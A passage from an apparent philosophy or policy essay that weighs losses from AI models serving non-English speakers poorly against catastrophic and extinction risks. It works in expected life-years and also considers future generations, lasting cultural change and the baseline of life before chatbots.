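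Scanlon's example also fits this comparison less well than it seems to, because the catastrophe is only a possibility. Spread over the world's 8.3 billion people, a 1% chance of a billion deaths gives each person about a 0.12% chance of losing 35 years, an expected loss of about 15 days. The underserved people in the illustration each lose about 18 days over ten years. The expected losses per person are therefore similar before anyone knows whether the catastrophe will happen, and become very different only if it does. People who focus on expected losses have less reason to reject the sum than those who focus on what the eventual victims would suffer.

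An average loss of 0.5% may also include some very large losses. For example, 1% of underserved people could lose half of a year's wellbeing, perhaps because of bad medical advice, while the other 99% lose nothing. In that case, 23 million people a year would suffer a serious loss, and Scanlon's argument would give no reason to dismiss them.

Small average losses are also very hard to measure. Suppose researchers gave half of a group good local-language chatbots and asked everyone to rate their lives from 0 to 10. If ten points stand for a year's wellbeing, a 0.5% loss is 0.05 points. Ratings typically have a spread of about 2 points, so the researchers would need roughly 25,000 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

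### Extinction and future generations

If the catastrophe kills everyone, a 1% chance of it means an expected loss of about 2.9 billion life-years, assuming 35 years lost per person. That is 25 times the 115 million in the illustration. Underserved people would have to lose more than 12% of their wellbeing every year for the totals to match.

Counting future generations makes the difference far larger. If humanity would otherwise survive for another 1,000 years with eight billion people alive at a time, extinction would prevent eight trillion life-years. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore an expected loss of 80 billion life-years, about 700 times the illustration's total. Even if 2.3 billion people lost all of their wellbeing for ten years, the loss would be only 23 billion life-years.

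The strength of this argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that preventing a future life is a loss. Some philosophers argue that people who never exist aren't deprived of anything, and on that view only the 2.9 billion life-years count, along with whatever people alive today would feel about humanity ending. The second is that extinction has a 1% chance of happening. It is much less likely than a catastrophe that kills one billion people, so the two shouldn't be given the same probability. If the chance of extinction is 0.01%, the expected loss to people alive today is 29 million life-years, which is less than in the illustration. With future generations included, it is still about 800 million.

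People who accept the future-generations argument will usually rank extinction risks above language gaps, even if they think extinction is very unlikely. People who don't accept it may reasonably rank them the other way, depending on the probability of extinction and the loss per person. Both positions are compatible with the same number of underserved people.

### Does lasting cultural change belong in the sum?

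Cultural change might also last for generations. If writing tools keep steering Indian writers towards Western styles, and later models learn from the resulting text, some ways of writing could become rarer even among people who never use the tools. A loss of 0.05% a year for a century would come to 115 million life-years for 2.3 billion people, the same as a loss of 0.5% a year for ten years.

It is hard to say who bears this loss. Someone who regrets that her children write about Diwali in stock phrases has lost something, but her great-grandchildren may never miss the older style and may like their own just as much. Cultures also constantly borrow from one another, often because people want to, so a shift towards American writing isn't necessarily bad. Some people think a variety of cultures is valuable in itself, regardless of who enjoys it, but adding up individual wellbeing leaves that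 value out.

The evidence is too thin to put a number on cultural change. Agarwal and colleagues observed 118 people in a single study, with no follow-up. For now, it seems better to report cultural change beside the life-years than to add it to them. Anyone who adds it should treat future effects the same way on both sides, because counting a century of cultural loss but only the present victims of a catastrophe would bias the comparison toward cultural loss.

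### Losses compared with what?

The 115 million life-years are a loss relative to a hypothetical world in which models work equally well for everyone. Compared with life before chatbots, underserved people could have gained. In Rwanda, the experts rated the usable models' answers in Kinyarwanda above those of local general practitioners and nurses, partly because the clinicians' answers were brief and omitted important information. In English, Gemini-2 scored 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners, so a drop of about 0.15 for using Kinyarwanda would remove less than a fifth of that lead. A Rwandan health worker could therefore be underserved compared with an English speaker and still be better off than she was without AI.

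Ratings of written answers may exaggerate the benefit, though. In Kenya, expert reviewers judged that AI advice improved notes and treatment plans, but patients' health did not clearly improve.

If projects are judged by how much good they could do, a missed benefit counts as much as a harm of the same size. For example, a good Kinyarwanda model that adds a day of wellbeing to someone's year is worth as much as a measure that prevents the loss of a day. But many people think making someone worse off is more serious than failing to help them. They would give the language gap less weight than a catastrophe with the same total loss, because most underserved people have probably gained something from AI or been unaffected by it.

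Language models may leave some people worse off than they were before. If a hospital replaces its nurses' telephone line with a chatbot that handles Zulu badly, a Zulu-speaking patient loses a service she used to have. A translator may lose work to a cheap model that clients accept despite its worse translations. An office worker in Dhaka could lose customers to competitors whose AI tools work better in their own language. Measuring the quality of a model's answers would not reveal these losses, because they depend on what the AI replaced and on what other people gained from it.
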